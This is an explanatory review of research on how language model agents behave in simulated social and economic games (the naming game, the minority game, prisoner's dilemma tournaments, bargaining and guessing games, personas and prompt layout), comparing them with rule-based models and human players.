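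Running thousands of language model agents would have been very expensive, so the researchers simulated them using a lookup table. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, the table stored the model's probability of choosing each word, and simulated agents used these probabilities instead of calling the model. In the cases the researchers checked, these simulations closely matched populations that did call the model.

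As populations grew, one word in a pair won more often, until above some size it won every run. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the size increased. The size needed for this ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". There were a few exceptions, including two word pairs on which large Llama populations never agreed.

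Chance matters less in a large group. If 24 agents make their first choices by coin flip, the share choosing one word typically differs from 50% by about ten percentage points, which can be enough to decide the outcome. With 10,000 agents, the difference is about half a point, so a small, consistent bias in how the model responds to its history decides which word wins.

Modellers can bias the naming game by letting agents prefer one word. This helps, but an agent's first choice is a poor measure of the bias to add. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", yet populations of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same individual tendencies, but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations settled on "her" while the other two settled on "his". Even for Phi-4, which fitted the biased naming game best, the predictions were far off for five of the eleven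 word pairs.

Anagnou and Salge argue that the shared word is no longer a convention in the usual sense above the threshold size. Conventions are arbitrary, like driving on the left or the right, and similar groups can end up with different ones. If every large population of one model settles on the same word, the word mainly reflects the model.

The table of probabilities that Flint and colleagues used as a shortcut is itself a rule, and agents that followed it behaved like the language model population. The simple prediction failed because theorists had assumed a symmetric rule instead of measuring the model's actual one. But this approach depends on the game being tiny. With ten words instead of two, the table would need more than ten billion entries.

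### The minority game

In the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two sides at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win. Traffic and trading are similar, since a quiet road or an unpopular bargain is only worth choosing while others leave it alone. Researchers usually measure coordination by how much the number of players on one side varies from round to round. If it stays close to half the total, almost half the players win each round.

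Suppose that 101 players each flip a fair coin. The attendance variance is 101 × 1/4, or about 25, so attendance is usually within five or so of the average of 50.5. If all 101 instead follow the same coin, attendance is either 0 or 101, the variance is 50.5², or about 2,550, and nobody ever wins. For the cases in between, let ρ be the average correlation between two players' choices. With N players who each choose either side half the time,

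variance = (N/4) × [1 + (N - 1)ρ]

With 101 players, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the variance from 25 to about 278. Slight similarity between players greatly increases the variance in a large group because every pair adds to it.

The standard rule-based players avoid much of this crowding because they have different strategies. Each player has a few randomly drawn strategies. A strategy is a table that lists which side to choose after each possible sequence of recent winning sides, and the player uses whichever one would have done best so far. Such populations can coordinate better than players who choose by coin flip, but they do worse when the history contains too little information for the number of players and many end up acting alike.

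Language models came close to the rule's typical outcomes in the minority game from the ten-simulation benchmark described earlier. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) instead examines how much a better model helps a player once many players have it. In the pilot, 11 agents ran on either Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides, its own recent choices and payoffs, and its score. Winners gained a point and losers lost one.

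### Herding or sharing

Before running the agents, they worked out two benchmarks. Suppose the smaller model's agents lean slightly towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε, and that each frontier agent chooses the opposite side with probability q. Counting a choice of the favoured side as +1 and of the other as -1, a smaller agent adds 2ε on average and a frontier agent adds -(2q - 1). The two groups balance when the frontier share is

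f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q - 1)

Separate runs gave estimates of 0.039 for ε and 0.737 for q. At these values, one frontier agent cancels out about six smaller ones, so the two sides balance when one agent in seven (14%) is a frontier agent. Going against the smaller agents' lean wins only below that share, because above it the frontier agents make their own side the crowded one.

The outcome then depends on whether the frontier agents adjust. In the herding benchmark, they all keep following the same rule, and the group loses. In the sharing benchmark, just enough of them take the less crowded side, and they keep an advantage that shrinks as their share grows. The table gives the frontier agents' average payoff per round minus the smaller agents'.

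| Frontier agents out of 11 | Measured | Herding | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | -0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | -0.04 | -0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | -0.33 | -0.30 | +0.36 |

The measurements closely track herding. In the mixed groups, the correlation between two frontier agents was 0.22 to 0.25, while between two smaller agents it was almost zero. A group of 11 copies of the frontier model had 2.6 times the variance of coin flips, and each agent lost 0.40 points per round. This is worse than chance, since 11 coin flippers would lose about 0.25 each. Eleven copies of Flash-Lite, the weaker model, did about as well as chance, losing 0.26 each.

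This is a small pilot with one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs for each mix. The lone frontier agent's advantage is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The smaller model's lean is also hard to distinguish from no lean, so the prediction of 14% could reasonably have been anywhere from 7% to 25%. The loss at six frontier agents doesn't show that they were reading the crowd, because six of 11 is a majority and any shared rule would put them on the crowded side whenever they all followed it. Chong and colleagues calculate that a shared rule unrelated to the crowd would give -0.28, about as close to the measured -0.33. The pilot does support the claim that the frontier agents acted alike and didn't learn to spread out over 100 rounds.

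### Why copies of one model move together

The results in both games have a common cause. Copies of a language model that receive similar prompts assign similar probabilities to their options, so they tend to favour the same ones. Random sampling adds noise to each choice but doesn't remove this shared tendency. If two agents each follow the same rule 74% of the time and deviate independently, their choices have a correlation of about 0.22, close to what the pilot measured. Many rule-based models have no such shared tendency, because the modeller makes the agents' choices independent or gives them different strategies.

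When language model agents share a bias toward the same option, they agree on a word faster, but the word is no longer chosen by chance. In the minority game, where agents need to differ, a shared bias produces crowding that gets worse as the population grows. The choices of eleven frontier agents playing together had a correlation of 0.16. If 101 agents had the same correlation, the attendance variance would be about 430, compared with 25 if they chose independently.

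Language models can crowd onto the same choice even without seeing a history of past rounds. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment that paired each of 16 language models with a copy of itself in simple two-player games. When the game rewarded different choices, the copies made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

To help the agents break the tie, Chong and colleagues added a private random number to each agent's prompt, which it could use like a coin flip. The correlation between frontier agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two frontier agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but it hardly changed in groups with three. The frontier agents didn't regain their advantage, and the lone frontier agent lost the small one it had. Few choices followed the number. The randomness needed also rises with the share of frontier agents. By the benchmark's formula,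 six frontier agents out of 11 would each have to replace more than 86% of their choices with coin flips to stay off the losing side.

Using different language models is another possibility, but it may not restore the independence that the simple models assume. Another study that Chong and colleagues cite found that the actions of different language models become more correlated as the models become more capable. Experiments with mixed-model pricing markets are also relevant to this possibility.

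## How do language model agents play standard economic games?

Around 1980, Robert Axelrod organised computer tournaments in which programmed strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Researchers have since entered language models in similar tournaments, where the models usually perform competitively. Whether they respond to incentives as theory predicts depends on the model, and successive models from the same company can play very differently.

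### Why tit-for-tat won

Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It can do no better than draw in any match, because it defects only after its opponent has defected. It still earned a higher total score than far more elaborate programs, because it cooperated for long stretches with willing partners and lost little to everyone else.

The usual payoffs in these tournaments are 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each and two permanent defectors earn 10 each. When the two kinds meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player earns 9. If five players of each kind all play one another, each tit-for-tat player totals 165 points and each defector totals 110.

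The advice drawn from the tournaments, to never defect first, punish defection at once and then forgive, works only against some mixes of opponents. A single tit-for-tat player among nine permanent defectors totals 81 points, while each defector totals 94.

### Language models against the classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments that mixed language models with programmed strategies. Most began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and strategies with above-average scores then gained copies at the expense of the others. Each language model's prompt contained the payoffs, the match history, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise its total score. The models made almost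 32,000 decisions and wrote a short reason for each.

Varying the chance that the game ends after each round tests whether the models behave as theory predicts. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a Grim player earns at least as much as defecting when the chance of another round is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the earlier, simpler game. In theory, mutual cooperation can therefore last when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

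| Models | Chance of ending | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's models responded as theory predicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating once cooperation could no longer benefit it. OpenAI's models barely responded at first, and GPT-4o mini then cooperated most when theory predicts the least cooperation. Short matches may explain part of that rise. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so most decisions are opening moves, and a player that opens by cooperating has little time to be provoked into defecting. Even so, GPT-4o mini's 96% cooperation rate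 is far from the prediction.

GPT-4o mini's generosity also hurt it in the 75% tournament, where it was extinct by the third phase while Gemini grew from two copies to 16. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. When the chance of ending was 10%, GPT-4o mini's generosity did no harm, and it grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. The most successful entrant in that tournament was a program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one copy means little, but GPT-4o mini's collapse at 75% is too large to dismiss.

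The models' written reasons fit these choices. In a sample coded by two other language models, Gemini mentioned the length of the game 94% of the time and OpenAI's models 76%. When the chance of ending was 25%, Gemini cooperated 63% of the time if it mentioned the game's length and 82% if it didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning shapes the decision, which is plausible, but a model might also write a reason to suit a choice it was already likely to make.

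The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed every programmed strategy except the guessing program and a random player. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. They differed most after a partner had exploited them, when Claude resumed cooperating 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) also found that language models did at least as well as the best classic strategies. The models were slower than people to adapt when an opponent switched strategy mid-game.

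### When the model writes the strategy

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had newer models write whole strategies in ordinary language instead of choosing move by move. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), then translated them into code. A simulated population began with four agents of each attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a random agent. The run ended when one attitude had taken over. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would win a third of the runs.

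The study tested four models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) with three styles of prompt each. The cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the aggressive attitude never won more than 27% of runs. With the plainest prompt, the aggressive attitude won 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other models.

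Mistakes made cooperation much more fragile. When eight of the 12 starting agents were aggressive and the simulation reversed 10% of moves at random, aggressive agents won between 52% and 77% of runs. They would have won 67% by chance alone.

A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), applied the method to four Chinese models. It had one outside model translate all the strategies into code, so that differences in coding ability could not affect the comparison. With the plainest prompt, aggression won 9% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for GLM-5.1, 2% for Kimi K2.5 and 1% for Qwen3-Max. The average is 5%, the same as for the four Western models, so the individual laboratory matters more here than the country.

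The cooperative attitude won most often in only six of the 12 Chinese combinations, but that count rose to nine when a different model translated a tenth of the strategies. The cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically towards each other, so which of them comes first is often close to random. The share won by aggressive strategies is more reliable.

These experiments show what rules language models write, which may differ from how the models play. Once written, the strategies run as rule-based agents, and cooperation wins largely for the same reason that tit-for-tat did. With the plainest prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies earned about 1 point per round against everyone, while its cooperative strategies earned 3 with each other. Rule-based theory should transfer well to agents that commit to a written strategy in advance, but an agent that decides afresh each round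 could depart from the theory's predictions.

### Why last year's result may not hold

Early language models were often more generous than theory or human behaviour would suggest. Brookins and DeBacker found in *Playing games with GPT* (2024) that GPT-3.5 usually didn't choose the strategy that maximised its payoff. In the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide some money, it split the money more fairly than people do. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment with 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cooperated more than people. Llama 3, however, exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

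More recent models nearly always defect when the game is played only once, at least when told to maximise their own points. In the *CoopEval* benchmark, they did so with and without extended reasoning, while GPT-4o, released in May 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Newer language models cooperate less than their predecessors in one model family and more in another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. In the social dilemmas, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 29% for Gemini 2.5 and 57% for Gemini 3.

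These are the fairest comparisons in the study, because each involves models from one product line playing similar opponents. The widest gap, between 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, is harder to interpret. It compares a very small model with a large one, and Opus faced only programmed strategies, while Nano also played other language models.

Unlike tit-for-tat, which has been the same rule since 1980, a name like Gemini covers a series of different decision rules. In the 2025 tournaments, Google's models were ruthless and OpenAI's were trusting. One generation later, by Affonso's figures, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated about nine times as often as GPT-5 Mini. OpenAI's larger and later GPT-5.4 then cooperated 48% of the time. Companies change the training data, model size and fine-tuning between releases, and none of these studies can separate the effects.

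The same model can also cooperate at different rates in two experiments. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88% of the time in the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, but 50% in Affonso's games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time in the tournament and 29% in Affonso's games. Both studies used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but they differed in the opponents, the prompts and how the game ended, and Affonso's figures also cover other social dilemmas. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting and should be reported with that setting.

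### Do newer models respond better to payoffs?

A model that cooperates for the wrong reason can seem to confirm a theory. De Melo, Feng and colleagues tested for this in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) using the harmony game. Cooperating in this game earns more whatever the other player does, so any player that understands the payoffs should always cooperate. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match the other player. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated.

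An older model may also play the game it thinks it recognises instead of the one it is given. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the payoff table of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o's rate of defection in the first round rose from 0% to 70% when it answered directly, but only to 35% when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, GPT-4o identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma, which the prompt hadn't named, and replaced some of the given payoffs with the usual ones.

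Newer models understand payoffs better but still play differently from one another. They differ most clearly in the last round of a game whose length everyone knows. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so in theory both players defect. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, between 10% and 20% of people cooperate even in the last round.

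In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and cooperated 57% of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated, as full backward induction predicts, but treating each round as a separate game could produce the same behavior.

De Melo and colleagues found similar contrasts over 20 rounds against a generous programmed partner. In the last round, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3 Pro's complete defection in Affonso's games. Even last-round behaviour, where theory is clearest, can change with the setting. The differences between models also matter in practice, because anyone who knows which model the other side is using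 could time a defection to exploit it.

### A bargaining game and a guessing game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. If both players care only about points, the responder should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer 1. These choices form an equilibrium in which each player makes the best choice available when it is their turn.

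Language model agents often play nothing like this, and their offers can be close to the human average of about 40%. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports an average offer of 41, with frequent rejection of low offers. Its agents had personas drawn from a survey of real people, which may have pushed them towards human behaviour. But Affonso gave the models no such personas, and Anthropic's models still offered 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

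A generous offer is weak evidence of fairness, because a selfish proposer may make one to avoid rejection. If responders accept an offer of 10 points out of 100 only 30% of the time and an offer of 40 95% of the time, a selfish proposer expects 27 points from the first and 57 from the second. Rejections are more revealing, because a responder who turns down 10 points gives them up to deny the proposer 90. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that several studies found that language models reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies comparing language models with people, cites a 2024 experiment in which agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore a better guide for a strong reasoner told to maximise points than for an agent with a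 looser goal.

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) describes the usual reasoning. Random guesses average 50, so a player who expects them should guess 33.3. A player who expects everyone to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, the next step gives 14.8, and the only equilibrium is 0.

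When people are asked to guess two-thirds of the average guess, they typically start at around 37. *Divergent Minds* reports that language models guess closer to the equilibrium of 0, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that larger models start lower. A lower guess isn't always better. If the average is 37, the winning number is about 25, and a player who reasons all the way to 0 does worse than one who stops after fewer steps.

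The more important difference is in how agents adapt when the game repeats. A simple learner that guesses two-thirds of the previous average brings the number down each round, from 37 to 25, 16, 11 and then 7. People also adjust their depth of reasoning as they play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* finds that a language model agent tends to keep the depth it started with. A strong model may therefore start near the equilibrium that the learners reach only at the end, while a weaker one may take much longer to reach it.

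### When only the group matches

The network experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues shows how a group can behave as expected while its members do not. It built on an earlier experiment with people. Evolutionary models had predicted more cooperation on a network where some players have many more neighbours than others, but the human players cooperated about equally on both kinds of network.

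The researchers rebuilt both networks with language model agents. One was a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with between two and 16 neighbours each. For each neighbour, an agent earned 7 units if both cooperated, 10 if it alone defected, and nothing otherwise. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. Of the nine models tried on the grid, Llama 4 came closest to the human results, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study.

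| | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, grid | 37% | 29% |
| Average cooperation, uneven network | 41% | 31% |
| Spread between individuals, grid | 17 points | 7 points |
| Spread between individuals, uneven network | 16 points | 15 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates. As with people, the uneven network made little difference to average cooperation, so the evolutionary prediction failed for the language model agents too. The match with the human curve, described earlier, comes partly from choosing the best of nine models. On the grid, the correlation with the human curve was 0.61 for the level of cooperation but only 0.28 for its changes from round to round.

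The agents' individual decision rules matched those of humans much less well. Each rule gives the probability that an agent cooperates, given its own last move and the share of its neighbours that cooperated. For agents on the grid that had just cooperated, this probability typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. For those that had just defected, it changed with the share of cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from the human pattern. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the 40-point gap to about 25 points, so a lack of randomness explains only part of the mismatch.

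Two populations with the same overall cooperation rate can respond differently to an attempt to change it. Suppose that 30% of choices in a grid population are cooperative, either because every agent cooperates 30% of the time or because 30% of agents always cooperate and the rest never do. The group curve is the same in both cases. In any round, about 24% of agents have no cooperator among their four neighbours (0.7⁴), but these are different agents each time in the first case and always the same ones in the second. A reward that persuades occasional cooperators to cooperate more often could work well in the first population and do nothing in the second, so the group curve can't be used to predict whether it will work.

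## What besides the payoffs moves a language model agent?

A rule-based agent responds only to the variables in its rule. If the rule uses a payoff and a neighbour's last move, giving the agent a job title, renaming the game or printing the history as a table does not affect its choice. A language model receives all of these in the same prompt as the payoffs, and any of them can affect its choice. In two recent experiments, changing the description of the agent moved the results by 75 percentage points or more while the payoffs stayed the same.

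### Personas against payoffs

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, built a four-player game in which an industrialist chooses whether to pollute or produce cleanly, a government whether to regulate, an environmental activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy green products or cheap ones. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. There are 53 scenarios, each with a short story and a payoff table for all 16 combinations of choices. In 41 of them, all four players taking the green action is a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium is for none of them to take it, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad call the tragedy of the commons.

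Payoffs can strongly favour one action. In a debt-crisis scenario, polluting earns the industrialist 6.5 to 15.5 points more than clean production, depending on what the others do, so a rule-based agent that maximises its payoff would always pollute.

The experiment varied whether agents had a persona or were just numbered players, and whether they saw the full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from the story. The industrialist's persona, for example, prefers profitability but worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation. One model played all four roles, five times for each scenario and condition. The table shows how often the four choices formed an equilibrium. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

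| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *12 tragedy scenarios* | | | | |
| Qwen-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65% |
| Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *41 green scenarios* | | | | |
| Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
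| Llama-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

In the tragedy scenarios, agents with personas almost never reached the equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Only the Qwen models reached it regularly, and only when they had no personas and could see the payoffs.

The equilibrium rates of zero make the agents look less responsive than they were. An equilibrium needs all four agents to choose the right action, so one activist who campaigns in character can prevent it. With personas and hidden payoffs, all four agents took the green action in 45% of the tragedy runs for Llama and 58% for Mistral, but they never did so when they could see the payoffs. The payoffs must therefore have changed some agents' choices, though never all four. In the green scenarios, the same agents with the same information all took the green action in more than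 90% of runs. Their behaviour therefore changed in the direction the incentives favoured, although the stories changed too and may explain part of the difference.

In the green scenarios, Qwen-32B without personas reached equilibrium in 96.1% of runs when it had only the story, but in 16.6% when it also had the payoffs. This is surprising because an agent that reasons from payoffs should do better with the payoff table. If the four agents make mistakes independently and equally often, each chose the right action about 99% of the time with only the story and 64% of the time when they also had the payoffs (0.64⁴ ≈ 0.17).

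Manoranjan and Gaikwad think that the roles and the story point all four agents to the same outcome, and that explicit payoffs without roles disrupt this coordination. They also acknowledge that a table of 16 combinations may have been too much for the models to process. Under either explanation, the 96.1% is weak evidence that the agents had worked out the equilibrium. With the same kind of information, the agents never reached the equilibrium in the tragedy scenarios. They may therefore have favoured green actions, which were the equilibrium in the other 41 scenarios.

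The comparison is also flawed because the prompt for agents without personas told them to choose based on the payoff information, so we can't separate the effect of removing the persona from the effect of that instruction. One alternative persona prompt told agents to maximise their payoff and use the persona only for style, but the paper pools its results with those of the other wordings, which together produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario. The paper's text also puts the tragedy share of Qwen-32B's equilibria in the last condition at 88.6%, while its tables imply 61% (54 out of 88).

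Anyone designing a fine or subsidy would also want to know whether a larger payoff could outweigh the persona. Acting in character may be worth a fixed number of points to an agent, which would have to be more than 6.5 for an industrialist that produced cleanly in the debt crisis. A large enough reward would then change the agent's choice. If the persona instead makes the model disregard the payoffs, no reward would be large enough. The experiment showed or hid the payoffs but didn't vary their size within a scenario, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

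All four models are small, and none is newer than 2024. More recent models follow payoffs much better in simple games, as the harmony game showed, so the near-zero rates may not hold for them.

### Relations between agents

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a related kind of text on larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Groups of three or five agents shared a simulated fishery and repeatedly decided how much to catch. The prompts described how the agents regarded one another, how far they trusted one another's statements, or how they responded to one another's proposals. The rules of the fishery stayed the same.

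In groups of three, entirely positive relations usually led to more sustainable fishing than entirely negative ones. The difference was statistically clear in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relation. But positive relations were not always better than no mention of relations. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 did about as well with positive relations as with no mention of them, Llama often did substantially better, and the two other models did better in some versions and worse in others. Stating that all relations were neutral also produced different results from not mentioning relations.

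The prompt told the agents to consider these relations when deciding, so part of the effect is that they followed instructions. The study also kept the incentives fixed, so it doesn't show whether a persona can outweigh a strong payoff in a larger model. In its debates on factual questions, where the agents had no resource to share, making all relations positive usually made the group's final answer less accurate than not mentioning relations.

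### The same content in different words

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of prompt wording by asking Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to reproduce the Hegselmann-Krause model, in which agents average nearby opinions, as in the opinion simulation described earlier. This rule determines how opinions should develop, so the researchers could measure the language models' errors against it. In one setting, rewording the prompt raised the share of opinions on the wrong side from 11.8% to 44.0%. Removing line breaks and apostrophes usually changed little, and its largest effect was an improvement, with the error falling from 2.1 to 1.2.

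Those models are long out of date, but newer ones can be just as sensitive. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both copies had the same persona, which told them to maximise their long-term payoff, study the opponent for exploitable patterns, adjust their strategy to gain an advantage and stay competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table, and ran each version 30 times.

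GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. It earned about 1.5 points less per round with the list, although both versions told it to maximise its payoff. The next table shows the percentage-point change in each model's cooperation rate from its rate with the paragraph.

| Model | Bulleted list | Two-column table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | -75.2 | -1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | -77.7 | -14.3 |
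| Gemini 2.5 Flash | -35.7 | -36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | -1.3 | -7.7 |

The paragraph and the list differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The list has a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", which is only a closing phrase in the paragraph. But the two-column table contains the same instruction, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 97% of the time with it. The layout, or the row labels that came with it, must therefore explain most of the gap between the list and the table. (The harness also recorded a defection whenever it failed twice to find a valid action in the output, so unreadable answers could account for some of the apparent defections.)

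Interaction can magnify an effect like this. Against four programmed opponents, including tit-for-tat, the switch from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average. Two copies playing each other can produce a larger change. Suppose that both play Grim after the first round and that a new layout lowers each one's chance of opening with cooperation from 98% to 70%, a drop of 28 points. The chance that both cooperate at the start, and so keep cooperating, then falls by 47 points, from 96% to 49%.

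Interaction between agents can also hide a prompt's effect. GPT-5.2's cooperation differed between the paragraph and the two-column table by an average of 59 points against the programmed opponents, but by only about one point when two copies played each other. Testing a single agent against fixed strategies can therefore greatly understate or overstate a prompt's effect in a population.

Other changes had smaller effects. Presenting the history as sentences instead of a table lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 6 points and had no statistically clear effect on the other three models.

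A second experiment by Ye and colleagues placed 100 agents with fixed opinions on a simulated social network. Rewriting their profiles from bullet points to prose almost never changed whether a GPT-5.2 agent posted, reposted, replied or stayed silent. But with prose profiles, these agents interacted with agents from other opinion groups about 5 percentage points more often, and the resulting network was less sorted by opinion. DeepSeek V4 Flash agents interacted with other groups about 7 points less often with prose, so a modeller can't apply the same correction to every model.

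### Reading other agents' signals

In many social models, agents also learn from what others do, and a language model has to make that inference on its own. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested this by rerunning nine laboratory experiments, on topics such as inventories, auctions and queues, with 11 language models. The language models often reproduced the human result when one agent made the decisions, but had more trouble when several agents interacted.

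The hardest experiment was about a queue. Four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product worth either $3.50 or nothing. Each starts with $4, and every week of waiting for delivery costs $1. The length of the wait depends on what earlier customers did. A customer who believes that the product is valuable with probability p gains on average by buying if

3.5p > weeks of waiting

So p has to be above 29% for a one-week wait, 57% for two weeks and 86% for three. If no customer knows the product's value, a longer wait only makes buying less attractive. If each customer has a 50% chance of knowing it, a long wait also suggests that informed customers wanted the product, which raises p, while a short one suggests that they turned it down. Adding informed customers should therefore make uninformed customers more willing to buy after a long wait and less willing after a short one.

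None of the 11 models showed both effects, buying more at long waits and less at short waits when informed customers were added. With a three-week wait, adding informed customers raised the share of uninformed customers who bought from 1% to 51% for Qwen-32B and to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. But with a one-week wait, both models bought almost every time with or without informed customers, so they did not treat an empty queue as a bad sign. For GPT-4, adding informed customers cut purchases at one week from 100% to 12%, but it rarely bought after longer waits in either case. The drop at one week looks like the right inference, although a general wariness of better-informed customers would also have produced it.

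Some of the smaller models failed at an earlier step. An informed customer only has to compare two amounts of money, but Llama 3B chose correctly just 39% of the time. Its purchases were therefore weak evidence of the product's value, so even a perfect reasoner further back in the queue would have learned little from the wait.

The models were much better at using a direct message. In another experiment, a manufacturer with a private demand forecast sends a message about it to a supplier, who then decides how much capacity to build. All 11 models sent messages that tracked the forecast, and 10 of them relied on the messages when playing the supplier. People do the same. Standard theory predicts that the message will be uninformative and that the supplier should ignore it, because the manufacturer benefits from extra capacity and can exaggerate without penalty. A rule-based model that assumes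 uninformative messages would therefore underestimate how much information these agents share.

The study used old models with any optional reasoning modes left off, so newer models may draw these inferences better. For models like those tested, a result that depends on agents learning from one another's actions is less likely to transfer than one that only requires comparing payoffs.

### Familiar games and recognised tests

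A language model agent may also play a game it remembers instead of the one in the prompt. Researchers can test for this by changing either the game's name and labels or its payoffs. An agent that works from the payoffs should play as before in the first case and adjust in the second. For example, subtracting 3 points for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma changes the usual payoffs for defection from 5 and 1 to 2 and -2. Cooperating still earns 3 or 0, so it is now better whatever the other player does. An agent that works from the payoffs should always cooperate, while one that repeats the textbook advice for a single round should still defect.

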